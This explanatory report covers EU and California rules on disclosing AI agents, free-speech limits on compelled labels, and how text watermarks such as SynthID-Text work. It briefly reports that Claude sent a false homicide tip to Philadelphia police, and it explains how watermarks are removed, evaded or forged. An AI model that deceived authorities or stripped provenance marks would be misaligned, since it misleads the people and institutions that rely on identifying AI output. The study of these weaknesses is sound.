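A provider that concludes its system is on the list but poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, must still register it. The European Parliament and Council considered it a fairer balance to remove unnecessary detail from these entries, and the amended Act no longer requires the provider to summarise its reasons in the database or list the countries where the system is available. The entry must still state which of the Act's conditions for this exception the provider relies on. The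 provider must also document its assessment, which national authorities can ask to see, but an applicant who suspects that an agent rejected her can no longer read in the database why the provider thinks the agent meets the condition.

The duty to register systems in the database can have little practical effect before 2 December 2027, when the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk begin to apply for the listed uses.

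### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches Article 50 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay no more than €60,000.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. Google's own agent would generally come under the AI Office, while a start-up's agent built on Google's model would usually come under a national authority. Anyone can complain to the national authorities. If one of them suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the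 Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

Companies that sign the code of practice can expect easier supervision. Authorities will focus on whether they follow the code, and can count that in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more questions, and the European Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. The guidelines call following an approved code a "legally certain" way to show compliance. This slightly overstates the code's legal effect, because the European Parliament and Council state that such codes give no presumption of conformity. A certificate under Warner's bill would offer more protection, since the regulator would have to overturn a presumption in the company's favour.

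Lawmakers and the Commission have made some allowances for the cost of marking. The four extra months for existing generators were meant to let companies adapt "without disrupting the market". In its guidelines, the Commission also accepts that marking can cost more than it is worth, and allows simpler metadata for some closed products, such as a car's navigation system. It is less flexible about disclosure to people, probably because a spoken sentence or a label costs very little.

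The duties are new, so there has been little time to complete a case under them. Before the AI Office can find a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and respect the company's right to a defence. It must publish its final decisions, including the company's name and any fine.

Complaints may be a poor way to find agents that hide what they are, because a restaurant manager who never realises that a caller was software has nothing to report. Marks in generated content are easier to check, since a researcher can generate 100 pictures and run them through the generator's detector. The authorities could test disclosure similarly, by signing up for an agent and asking it to phone one of their own offices.

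## California's bot law and the limits on compelled disclosure

California enacted its bot law, SB 1001, in 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The law forbids only deliberate deception by someone who wants to make a sale or sway an election, whereas the newer Article 50 protects people in the EU whether or not anyone means to deceive them.

### What the bot law forbids

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* reproduces the law's central rule. A person breaks it only by doing four things together:

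- using a bot to communicate with another person in California online
- intending to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity
- doing so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication
- aiming to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

According to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), a bot is an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that an account is a bot is not liable under the law. The law does not require disclosure for bots that are not used to deceive, and it exempts the platforms on which bots appear.

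Suppose Redwood Solar, a company in Fresno, has an AI agent that sells roof panels:

| What the agent does | Does the bot law forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Posts in a local forum as a neighbour whose bills fell by half, a story the company made up | Yes |
| Chats with a homeowner as "Jamie", quotes correct prices and never mentions that it is software | Probably not, because the information about the panels is true |
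| Phones her instead | Probably not, because "online" refers to websites and apps |
| Orders brackets through a supplier's website | No, because no person is on the other side |
| Writes to the city council under an invented name to oppose a planning rule | No, because a council vote isn't an election |
| Posts from an account that the company's owner also uses | Possibly not, because a person may be behind too many of the posts |

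Selling as "Jamie" is probably the most common of these, and the law doesn't cover it because a false identity alone isn't enough. A prosecutor would also have to show that Redwood meant to deceive the homeowner about what Jamie told her. This intent would be easier to show if Jamie claimed to have had the same panels on its own roof for six years. Schwartz (2019) expected public-service bots to be mostly unaffected, since they don't sell or campaign. The law wouldn't have covered the false homicide tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police for the same reason.

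The law has had little visible effect and doesn't seem to have led to any major fine or judgment since 2019. It sets no penalty of its own and gives victims no right to sue, although Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that regulators and plaintiffs may try to use California's unfair competition law. Intent is hard to prove, and, as in the EU, people don't complain about bots they never notice. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, partly by defining generative AI, but a committee held the bill back in August 2025.

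### Newer rules for chatbots and calls

Legislators have had more success with laws for particular kinds of bot. AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses mustn't present their chatbots as human. They must also disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably think otherwise, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove intent to deceive. If a customer asks for a human, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The law takes effect in 2027, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026).

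AB 1609 applies only to chatbots that serve customers. It would cover Jamie if Redwood were large enough, but not an agent that a homeowner sends to haggle with Redwood's staff, while the EU's rule covers both.

An earlier California law, SB 243, has required a similar notice from companion chatbots since January 2026. It excludes bots "used only for customer service", according to Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*. Other states have chosen different triggers. Utah requires a company to answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with an AI, and Maine requires a notice in consumer transactions where a chatbot could pass for a person. New York passed a law in 2025 on advertisements with "synthetic performers", meaning AI-generated people who don't resemble anyone identifiable. Tobey, Carr and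 Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that New York's law leaves out audio-only advertisements, while a bill that California's legislature passed in 2026 would include them.

Phone calls come under older rules on automated calling. California's AB 2905, in force since January 2025, requires callers who use automatic dialling devices to say, in a natural voice, when a recorded message uses an artificial voice. Redwood might argue that a live conversation with Jamie isn't a recorded message. That argument would be harder to make under the federal law on robocalls, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under that law. Companies therefore generally need a person's consent before they make such a call. The federal rules also require the caller to name the business responsible,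 but not to mention AI.

### The AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act deals with generated images, video and audio. The legislature passed it in 2024 and postponed its start to 2 August 2026 through California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which also added duties for online platforms and camera makers. SB 1000 then rewrote the Act on 30 September, with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the changes:

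| | From 2 August 2026 | From 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Providers whose generator has more than a million monthly users | Providers of any generator that the public can use in California |
| Visible mark | Providers must offer users the option | No duty |
| Hidden mark | Compulsory | Compulsory, except for minor changes such as cropping |
| Checking tool | A free detection tool | A free verification tool, which may be another company's |

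The duty to offer a visible mark lasted 59 days. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1000* (2026) gives the case against such labels made by the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker. He thinks they create a two-way signal, "implying that unlabeled content is authentic" and that labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. This is a real danger when many generators leave no label. But a homeowner who sees an AI-generated picture of a Redwood roof now gets no sign that it is AI-generated unless she or the website checks for the hidden mark. China, by contrast, requires labels that people can see.

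The hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. It must also show whether the system created the content or only altered it. The Act calls for marks that are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. This is demanding for present techniques because people can strip out C2PA metadata, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Newsom signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks the same day he signed SB 1000, according to Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

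If a company that licenses a generator to others knows that a licensee has disabled the marks, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning, but it doesn't have to look for violations. A licensee that receives a warning has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it.

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, so a 30-day violation would cost $150,000. Only public authorities can sue. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check for the hidden data and show users what they find, and websites that offer generators may not knowingly include ones that don't mark their output. Requirements for makers of cameras and recorders begin in 2028.

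The Act does little to identify agents because its marking duties don't cover text. Redwood's generated pictures need a hidden mark, and a voice message from Jamie would too, but Jamie's chats, emails and orders don't.

### Whether federal action has displaced these laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override some of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months later. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, and argues that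 neither a president nor an agency can erase them. That claim is too broad as a general rule, because agencies can override state law where Congress has given them the power. However, Congress has passed no general AI law that gives them that power.

Congress could still pass a preemption law. A House draft from June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bot law would probably survive such a suspension because it governs how people use bots. The Transparency Act would be more exposed because it requires companies to build marks into their generators. A Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still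 debating federal preemption on 2 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). California's disclosure laws therefore remain in force.

### When a state may compel a statement

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. Three Supreme Court cases largely determine what a state can require people to disclose.

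*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement reasonably relates to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

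The Court refused to extend this lighter test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), where it ruled 5–4 against a California law on pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion. Licensed centres had to post a notice about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The test didn't cover this notice because it wasn't about the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial topic. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no licence. Although this was a fact about the centres themselves, the Court found the requirement unjustified and too burdensome. A centre with a billboard that read "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word notice, in as many as 13 languages.

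*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) protects anonymous speech. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name, and the Supreme Court struck down the law she was fined under.

Requiring Jamie to tell customers "I am an AI" would resemble the rule in *Zauderer*. The statement is short and true, it concerns Redwood's own service, and a buyer may well care about it. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a rule that made paid fundraisers tell donors how much of the money reached charities, but it remarked that a state could require them to disclose their professional status.

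The case for compelled disclosure is weaker outside commerce. A bot that posts political jokes isn't selling anything, and a label can change how people take the joke. Lamo and Calo (2019) also object in *Regulating Bot Speech* that if officials suspect an anonymous account is an unlabelled bot, the person behind it may have to come forward to prove she is human. A similar dispute arose over SB 1159, a 2026 California bill under which AI systems don't count as "persons" in public engagement with government. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, local governments supported the bill as a defence against floods of fake comments, while Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition objected that it created barriers to participation.

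The bot law is easier to defend because it is narrow. A state can more easily justify punishing a lie told to win a sale than requiring a label on every automated account. The election provision is more vulnerable because courts protect political speech most strongly, but it too covers only knowing deception.

A broader California law, AB 2839, restricted deceptively altered election material and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, partly because a label of the required size would have filled the screen, and struck it down in August 2025. A three-second notice at the start of a sales call is a much lighter burden than such a label.

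**"I act for this person."** A state could probably require an agent making a sales call to name the business behind it, since federal rules already require this. Requiring every agent to name its principal would be much harder to defend. If a teacher used an agent to distribute criticism of her school board, the duty would take away her anonymity, as Ohio's law did to McIntyre. Supporters could reply that voters need to know who is paying for a campaign, and the Court upheld disclosure rules for election advertisements in *Citizens United* (2010). That ruling supports a duty for large political spenders, but not for everyone who has an agent send a letter.

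A state could also require disclosure to someone other than the public. The AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025) compares "you are talking to an AI" notices to ingredient labels, which are sometimes useful but convey little. It suggests that companies could share some facts only with trusted intermediaries, who would pass them on to people with a right to know. The escrow proposed by Hadfield and colleagues would work this way, and a court could decide whether the teacher had done anything that justified naming her.

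Providers could argue that a compulsory hidden watermark makes them transmit a statement the state has written. California could answer that the mark is a technical specification, like a serial number, and that people notice it only if they look for it. The mark should be easier to defend than the labels in *Kohls* because its content is factual and it interrupts nobody. But *Zauderer* concerned advertising, so a court might apply a stricter test to a mark on political speech, such as a user's satirical picture of a mayor.

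The unique identifier also creates a problem for anonymity. If the provider records which account generated which picture, someone with a subpoena could use the identifier to learn the cartoonist's name. SB 1000 generally forbids the verification tool from revealing personal information without consent, but it doesn't stop providers from keeping their own account records. An identifier that the provider couldn't connect to an account would protect anonymity better.

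Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it is. Even if the output isn't speech, a compelled notice would raise First Amendment questions, because the company would have to make a statement it might prefer not to make.

### What disclosure does to sales and trust

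The best-known experiment on disclosure gives companies a strong reason not to disclose. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a bot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers thought the same bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it disclosed this.

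That result is from before most people had used a capable chatbot, and Luo and colleagues found a smaller drop among customers who had experience with AI. Later studies suggest that the effect depends heavily on what people want from the conversation.

Labeling political messages as AI-generated may not make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels had no significant effect on that shift, even though 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it. A campaign that disclosed its bots would therefore lose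 little influence, and the disclosure would do little to protect voters from being persuaded.

The results were different for emotional support. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found across nine studies with 6,282 participants that people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. A label disclosing AI use could therefore hurt companion apps more than political campaigns.

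People may also welcome a disclosed AI if it offers them something. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with about 70,000 job applicants in the Philippines. Some applicants could choose between a human and an AI interviewer, and 78% of them chose the AI. This result is compatible with the Chinese experiment because the applicants wanted a job, while the customers in China had received an unrequested sales call.

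A company that hides its AI also risks exposure. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed using AI for their work lost trust, but that people exposed by someone else lost more. A company that hides its AI is therefore relying on not being caught, and on sales calls the risk may seem low.

Suppose a large retailer's undisclosed chatbot holds 1,000 conversations and makes 250 sales, each worth $200 in profit. If disclosure had the same effect as in the 2019 experiment, the retailer would lose about 200 of those sales, or $40,000. AB 1609 allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. If a court treated the whole campaign as one violation, the retailer would still be about $35,000 better off than if it had disclosed the chatbot, even after paying the maximum penalty. If the court counted each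 conversation as a violation, the maximum penalty would be nearly $10 million. The text doesn't specify how to count violations, so the size of the penalty depends largely on how the first prosecutors and courts read it.

Companies can also limit lost sales by delaying disclosure. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the call hurt sales less. The EU requires the notice by the start of the interaction, but AB 1609 requires only that it be clear, conspicuous and in the same medium as the conversation. A retailer could therefore try to delay the notice until the customer had nearly decided to buy.

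## Watermarks in text: Google's SynthID-Text

The EU's marking duty covers text, which California's AI Transparency Act leaves out. A label at the top of an email is lost when someone copies only the text below it, so AI companies put the mark in the choice of words. The best-documented method in wide use is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models and Anthropic has adapted for Claude.

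### How a secret key can steer the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software normally uses a random number to pick one according to these probabilities. Suppose Piotr asks an agent to email his landlord about a broken boiler, and it has written "Please send someone to". The model might give "fix" a probability of 50%, "repair" 30% and "mend" 20%, and any of them would fit.

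A watermark replaces that random number with one that the software calculates from a secret key and the preceding words. The landlord sees an ordinary email. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words fit the key more often than they would by chance. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but anyone who knows pi could later work out where they came from.

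*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) traces the idea of watermarking machine-generated text to a 2011 method that Google Translate presumably used to keep its own translations out of its training data. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a version for large language models in 2022.

### The green list

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the method that most later work builds on. At each step, the key and the preceding text determine a new list of "green" tokens. The software adds a bonus to these tokens' scores before converting all the scores to probabilities. If "repair" is green and the other two words aren't, a bonus of 1 multiplies the odds of "repair" by about 2.7 and raises its probability from 30% to 54%.

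To check a text, the detector rebuilds each list and counts the green tokens. As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) points out, this takes the key but not the model. The test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where g is the number of green tokens, T is the number of all tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The bottom line is the standard deviation, roughly how far the count usually strays by luck. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 65% of the tokens in a text turn out to be green:

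| Tokens (T) | Green by chance (γT) | Green found (g) | Standard deviation | z | False alarms per million human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 26 | 3.16 | 1.9 | About 29,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 260 | 10 | 6 | About 0.001 |

The last column shows how many human texts would score at least this high by luck. For 40 tokens, an exact count gives about 40,000 instead, because the bell curve behind the z-score is only approximate for such a short text. The share of green tokens is the same in both rows, but z grows with the square root of the length, so a text ten times as long scores about 3.2 times as high. A full page to the landlord would therefore be strong evidence, though two sentences would prove very little.

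A larger bonus makes shorter texts detectable, but it also pushes the model towards words it would otherwise be unlikely to choose. SynthID-Text is designed to reduce this trade-off between a strong watermark and natural writing.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, replaced the bonus with a knockout tournament between candidate words. The software uses the key and the preceding few tokens to give every token a score for each round. In a two-round tournament with scores of 0 or 1, Piotr's three words might have these:

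| Word | Model's probability | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fix | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| repair | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| mend | 20% | 1 | 0 |

The software first draws four candidates using the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. Say it draws "fix", "repair", "fix" and "mend". In round 1, "repair" beats the first "fix" and "mend" beats the second. In round 2, "repair" beats "mend", so the agent writes "repair". The software breaks any tie at random. Each extra round doubles the number of candidates, so 30 rounds would need more than a billion. In practice, the software calculates the outcome without drawing them all.

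The detector looks up the scores of the words in the finished text. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) notes that it doesn't have to run the model, as with the green list. In a human text, about half of the scores are 1. In a marked text the share is higher, because when two different words compete, the winner scores 0 only if both words do, which happens a quarter of the time. With the probabilities above, two random draws are different words 62% of the time, so the average score in round 1 is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.62, or about 0.65.

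The model's word probabilities stay the same on average, because a different key would have favoured "fix" or "mend" just as readily, and only words the model might have chosen anyway can win. The probabilities are preserved only when each match has two candidates. With three or more, the mark gets stronger but the probabilities shift. The draw still involves some chance, so the same request can produce different answers, whereas Aaronson's method always picks the same word for the same prompt and key, according to *MirrorMark* (2026).

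### The test in Gemini

To test whether watermarking affects quality, Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to a portion of Gemini's traffic and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of the ordinary model. Dathathri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference across nearly 20 million responses. In a separate study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

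This is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the mark. It is weaker evidence about specialised work, since few people would press thumbs-down over a slightly worse word in a contract. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced its own marks in August 2026, some people claimed that watermarking makes AI writing worse, and that experts rejected this claim.

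### Who marks text in 2026

| Company | Method | Where it marks text | Who outside the company can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | The Gemini app and website, and text that developers get through its programming interface (API) | Nobody, through any public tool |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through other companies' clouds | Approved organisations |
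| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in the EU; optional for API customers | Researchers first |

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May 2024 that text in Gemini would be watermarked. It has been harder to find out whether this also applies to the API, which developers use to build their own agents. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the owner of a small European game asked because EU law required the game's text to have a mark. The first reply was that API text had none and that Google didn't plan to add one, but the same person later corrected this and said that it did have one. A developer can't confirm either answer by looking at the text, because the mark is invisible.

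Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text marks, from the newest to Claude Opus 3. The mark may be unreliable on six of the older ones if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it would mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let API customers choose to turn the marks on (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). An agent built on OpenAI's API may therefore send unmarked email. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI's method limits how much the mark can reduce the variety of the model's word choices. A lower limit makes answers more varied but the mark harder to detect.

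### Short and predictable text

Most of what an agent sends is short. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages when set to flag no more than 1% of human-written ones. Two hundred tokens is a fairly long email. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different watermark on two models and detected about half of marked texts at 100 tokens and a quarter to a third at 50.

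Predictable text is harder to watermark, because a watermark needs a choice between words. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is right, so the key cannot affect the choice. If the model gives one word a probability of 99%, two draws are nearly always the same word, and the average score in the first round of the tournament is about 0.505 instead of 0.65. A detector using only this score would then need about 360,000 tokens to reach z = 6.

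Software code is often like this, since a program may break if the model picks another symbol, although names and comments leave some room. *Who Wrote this Code?* addressed the problem in 2023, the year the green list was introduced. Form entries are even harder to mark, because when the agent enters Piotr's postcode, the date the boiler failed and a price of €480, every character has to be correct. In the version of SynthID-Text that *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) tested on medical questions, the first four tokens of an answer had no mark, because the software needs four earlier tokens. Many form entries have four tokens or fewer, so that version would leave them unmarked.

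### False alarms with a single key

The z-test above treats each token as a separate coin toss, which is too optimistic. People repeat common word pairs, so a key that happens to make pairs such as "of the" green will repeatedly give human writing high scores. A provider uses one key for everything, so it can't rely on a guarantee that holds only on average over all possible keys. If 90% of keys never flagged a human text and the other 10% flagged one in ten, the average false positive rate would be 1%, but a provider with a bad key would wrongly flag 10% of human texts.

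In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran seven text detectors on human and other unmarked texts, usually 10,000 from each collection, with 1,000 keys for each detector and an advertised false-alarm rate of 1%. On the worst collection, nearly 15% of green-list keys had a real false-alarm rate above 1.5%. OpenAI's method, which they had to rebuild from its technical report, did better. Only 4.5% of its keys exceeded 1.5%, though a few still flagged more than 2% of unmarked texts.

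SynthID-Text's main detector uses a trained statistical model, and nobody can calculate in advance what score a human text should get, so engineers have to set the threshold by running the detector on a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues set it on ordinary web pages, the detector worked well on other web pages from the same source, but with the average key it wrongly flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code. A simpler SynthID test, which averages the scores, kept a false positive rate close to 1% for most keys. *TextSeal* (2026) reports the same sharp decline on unfamiliar text for the trained detector and avoids using it for this reason. Google and Anthropic haven't published the details of their detectors, so theirs may be better.

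When a detector's average false-alarm rate over all keys is known, a stricter threshold can guard against bad keys. If the threshold brings that average down to 0.0025%, at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, because any more would push the average higher. The chance of drawing such a key plus the false-alarm rate of any other key is then at most 1%. On 1,000-token passages, the stricter threshold barely reduced detection for OpenAI's method, which still caught 99.9%, but the simpler SynthID test fell from about 98% to 93%. Detection fell more on short passages. This remedy doesn't work for SynthID's main detector, because its average false-alarm rate isn't known.

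An error rate of 2% instead of 1% hardly matters to a website that only wants to estimate how much of its mail comes from AI, but it matters a great deal to someone whom a court or an employer accuses based on one email.

### Edits, translation and models without marks

Editing weakens a mark quickly. In the OpenAI figures that Rijo reports, detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. This is partly because OpenAI's method and SynthID-Text both calculate the pattern for each token from the four before it, so the signal at any point survives only if five tokens in a row stay the same. If a quarter of the tokens change at random, the signal survives at 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of positions. A text that scored z = 6 would then score about 1.4.

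A method that looked back only one token would keep about 56% of its signal. But it would also encounter the same pairs of words more often, which produces bad keys. Designers have to choose between marks that survive editing and marks that rarely give false positives, and the second seems more important for identifying agents.

Paraphrase and translation remove more of a watermark than editing does, because they replace most of the words. If Piotr runs his agent's email through a translator that adds no mark, the original mark is gone. But if he writes the email himself in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version has Claude's mark, since Claude chose every word.

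Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the largest gap. SynthID-Text works in the software that chooses the model's words, and anyone running that software can leave the watermark out. Researchers have also tried putting the mark in the model itself. GaussMark, one of the methods that Dao and colleagues tested, slightly changes some of the model's internal numbers, so there is no separate step to switch off. This helps only if the company adds the mark before releasing the model, and it doesn't cover the unmarked models people have already downloaded.

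### Forged marks

A mark can also point to the wrong source. In a May 2026 study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) counted how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of a technique's reliability. Forgers don't always need to break the cryptography. If the agent's email says the boiler is safe to use until Thursday and the landlord changes "safe" to "unsafe", nearly all of the pattern remains, and a detector will still attribute the email to the model.

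A text watermark is useful because it can still be detected after the text is edited, but for the same reason it can't show that a particular sentence came from the model. The signed IDs proposed by Chan and colleagues don't have this weakness, because any edit breaks the signature.

### Secret and public detectors

Anyone with the key to an ordinary watermark can forge the mark and detect it, including checking whether an edited text still has it. Companies therefore keep their keys secret and run the detectors themselves. Even if the key stays secret, a detector that accepts unlimited queries gives some help to someone trying to remove a mark.

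Secrecy prevents many people who receive a text, such as Piotr's landlord, from checking it for a watermark. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Google opened its SynthID detector to users worldwide on 7 October 2026, but only for images and videos. In the forum thread, Google's staff confirmed that there was no public tool for text from its hosted models. Google's open-source detector works only for developers who run a model themselves and have their own keys. Anthropic lets regulators, law enforcement, journalists, researchers and some other organisations apply for access to its detector. OpenAI is giving access to researchers first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

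Public-key cryptography might reduce the conflict by using one key to add a mark and another to check it, as with digital signatures. *DHMark* (2026) proposes a watermark of this kind, which adds up many weak signals across a text. It is a research design, and none of the three companies has announced anything like it.

Someone who receives an email of unknown origin would also have to ask every provider, because Anthropic's key finds only Claude's mark. A shared method would make this easier, but models currently split text into different tokens, and a detector has to split the text exactly as the model did. *ByteMark* (2026) proposes putting the pattern in the characters instead, so that one detector with the right key could check the output of different models. It illustrates this with the letters of "tea". If the key makes two of the three letters green, the word scores two thirds.

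### Why no watermark can stop a determined remover

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, it is impossible to create a "strong" watermark, one that an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase without making the text much worse.

The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the request. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that often keep the text good and that, after enough of them, can turn one good answer into almost any other. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

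In outline, the attack must succeed because, after enough changes, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the request. A detector that still flagged it would be useless, because it would also have to flag most good answers, including those that people wrote. Zhang and colleagues also removed three existing language-model watermarks with only a small loss of quality.

The result depends on there being many good answers to a request. If there are only a few, the attacker has few alternatives to switch to, but there is also little room for a watermark. The attacker may also find it hard to check the quality of a long technical report, although Zhang and colleagues expect both abilities the attack needs to become easier to obtain as models improve. AI progress since 2023 supports that expectation.

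Defenders of watermarks usually point out, correctly, that most people never try to remove them. A letting agency that sends 5,000 AI-written emails a month has no reason to disguise them, and when a tenant forwards one without its label, the watermark may still be there. Google DeepMind makes a similarly modest case when it describes SynthID as a building block and not "a silver bullet". But an operator who cooperates fully could simply sign or label the emails, and a fraudster will remove the watermark or use a model without one. Watermarks are therefore mainly useful for identifying text from careless operators, who are probably numerous.

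### What a text watermark shows about an agent

A positive result usually identifies the company behind the model, but seldom the agent and almost never the principal. Anthropic says nothing in its mark or key can reveal the user, the organisation or the conversation. Because so many agents share the same few models, learning that an email came from Claude leaves thousands of possible senders. The provider's records could narrow down the senders, but only if the provider kept those records and a court or the police could obtain them.

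In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Haiku now watermarks its text by default, and organisations like the police can apply to use the detector. If a similar tip arrived today and was long enough, the police might learn that Claude had probably been involved. They wouldn't learn whether an agent had invented the sighting or a real witness had asked Claude to translate her statement, so if they discarded the tip because of the watermark, they could lose a witness.

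A watermark could in principle carry an identifier, but the text would have to be long. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) extends SynthID's tournament to encode a short message, and MirrorMark is also designed to embed one. An identifier of 20 bits, or yes-or-no digits, could distinguish about a million agents. A 400-token email has 20 tokens for each bit. If each token indicates the correct value 65% of the time, as in the green-list example, a simple majority vote gets a single bit right about 91% of the time, but all 20 right only about 16% of the time. With 2,000 tokens, it gets all 20 right about 98% of the time. Better coding would reduce the length needed, but a two-line message would still be too short.

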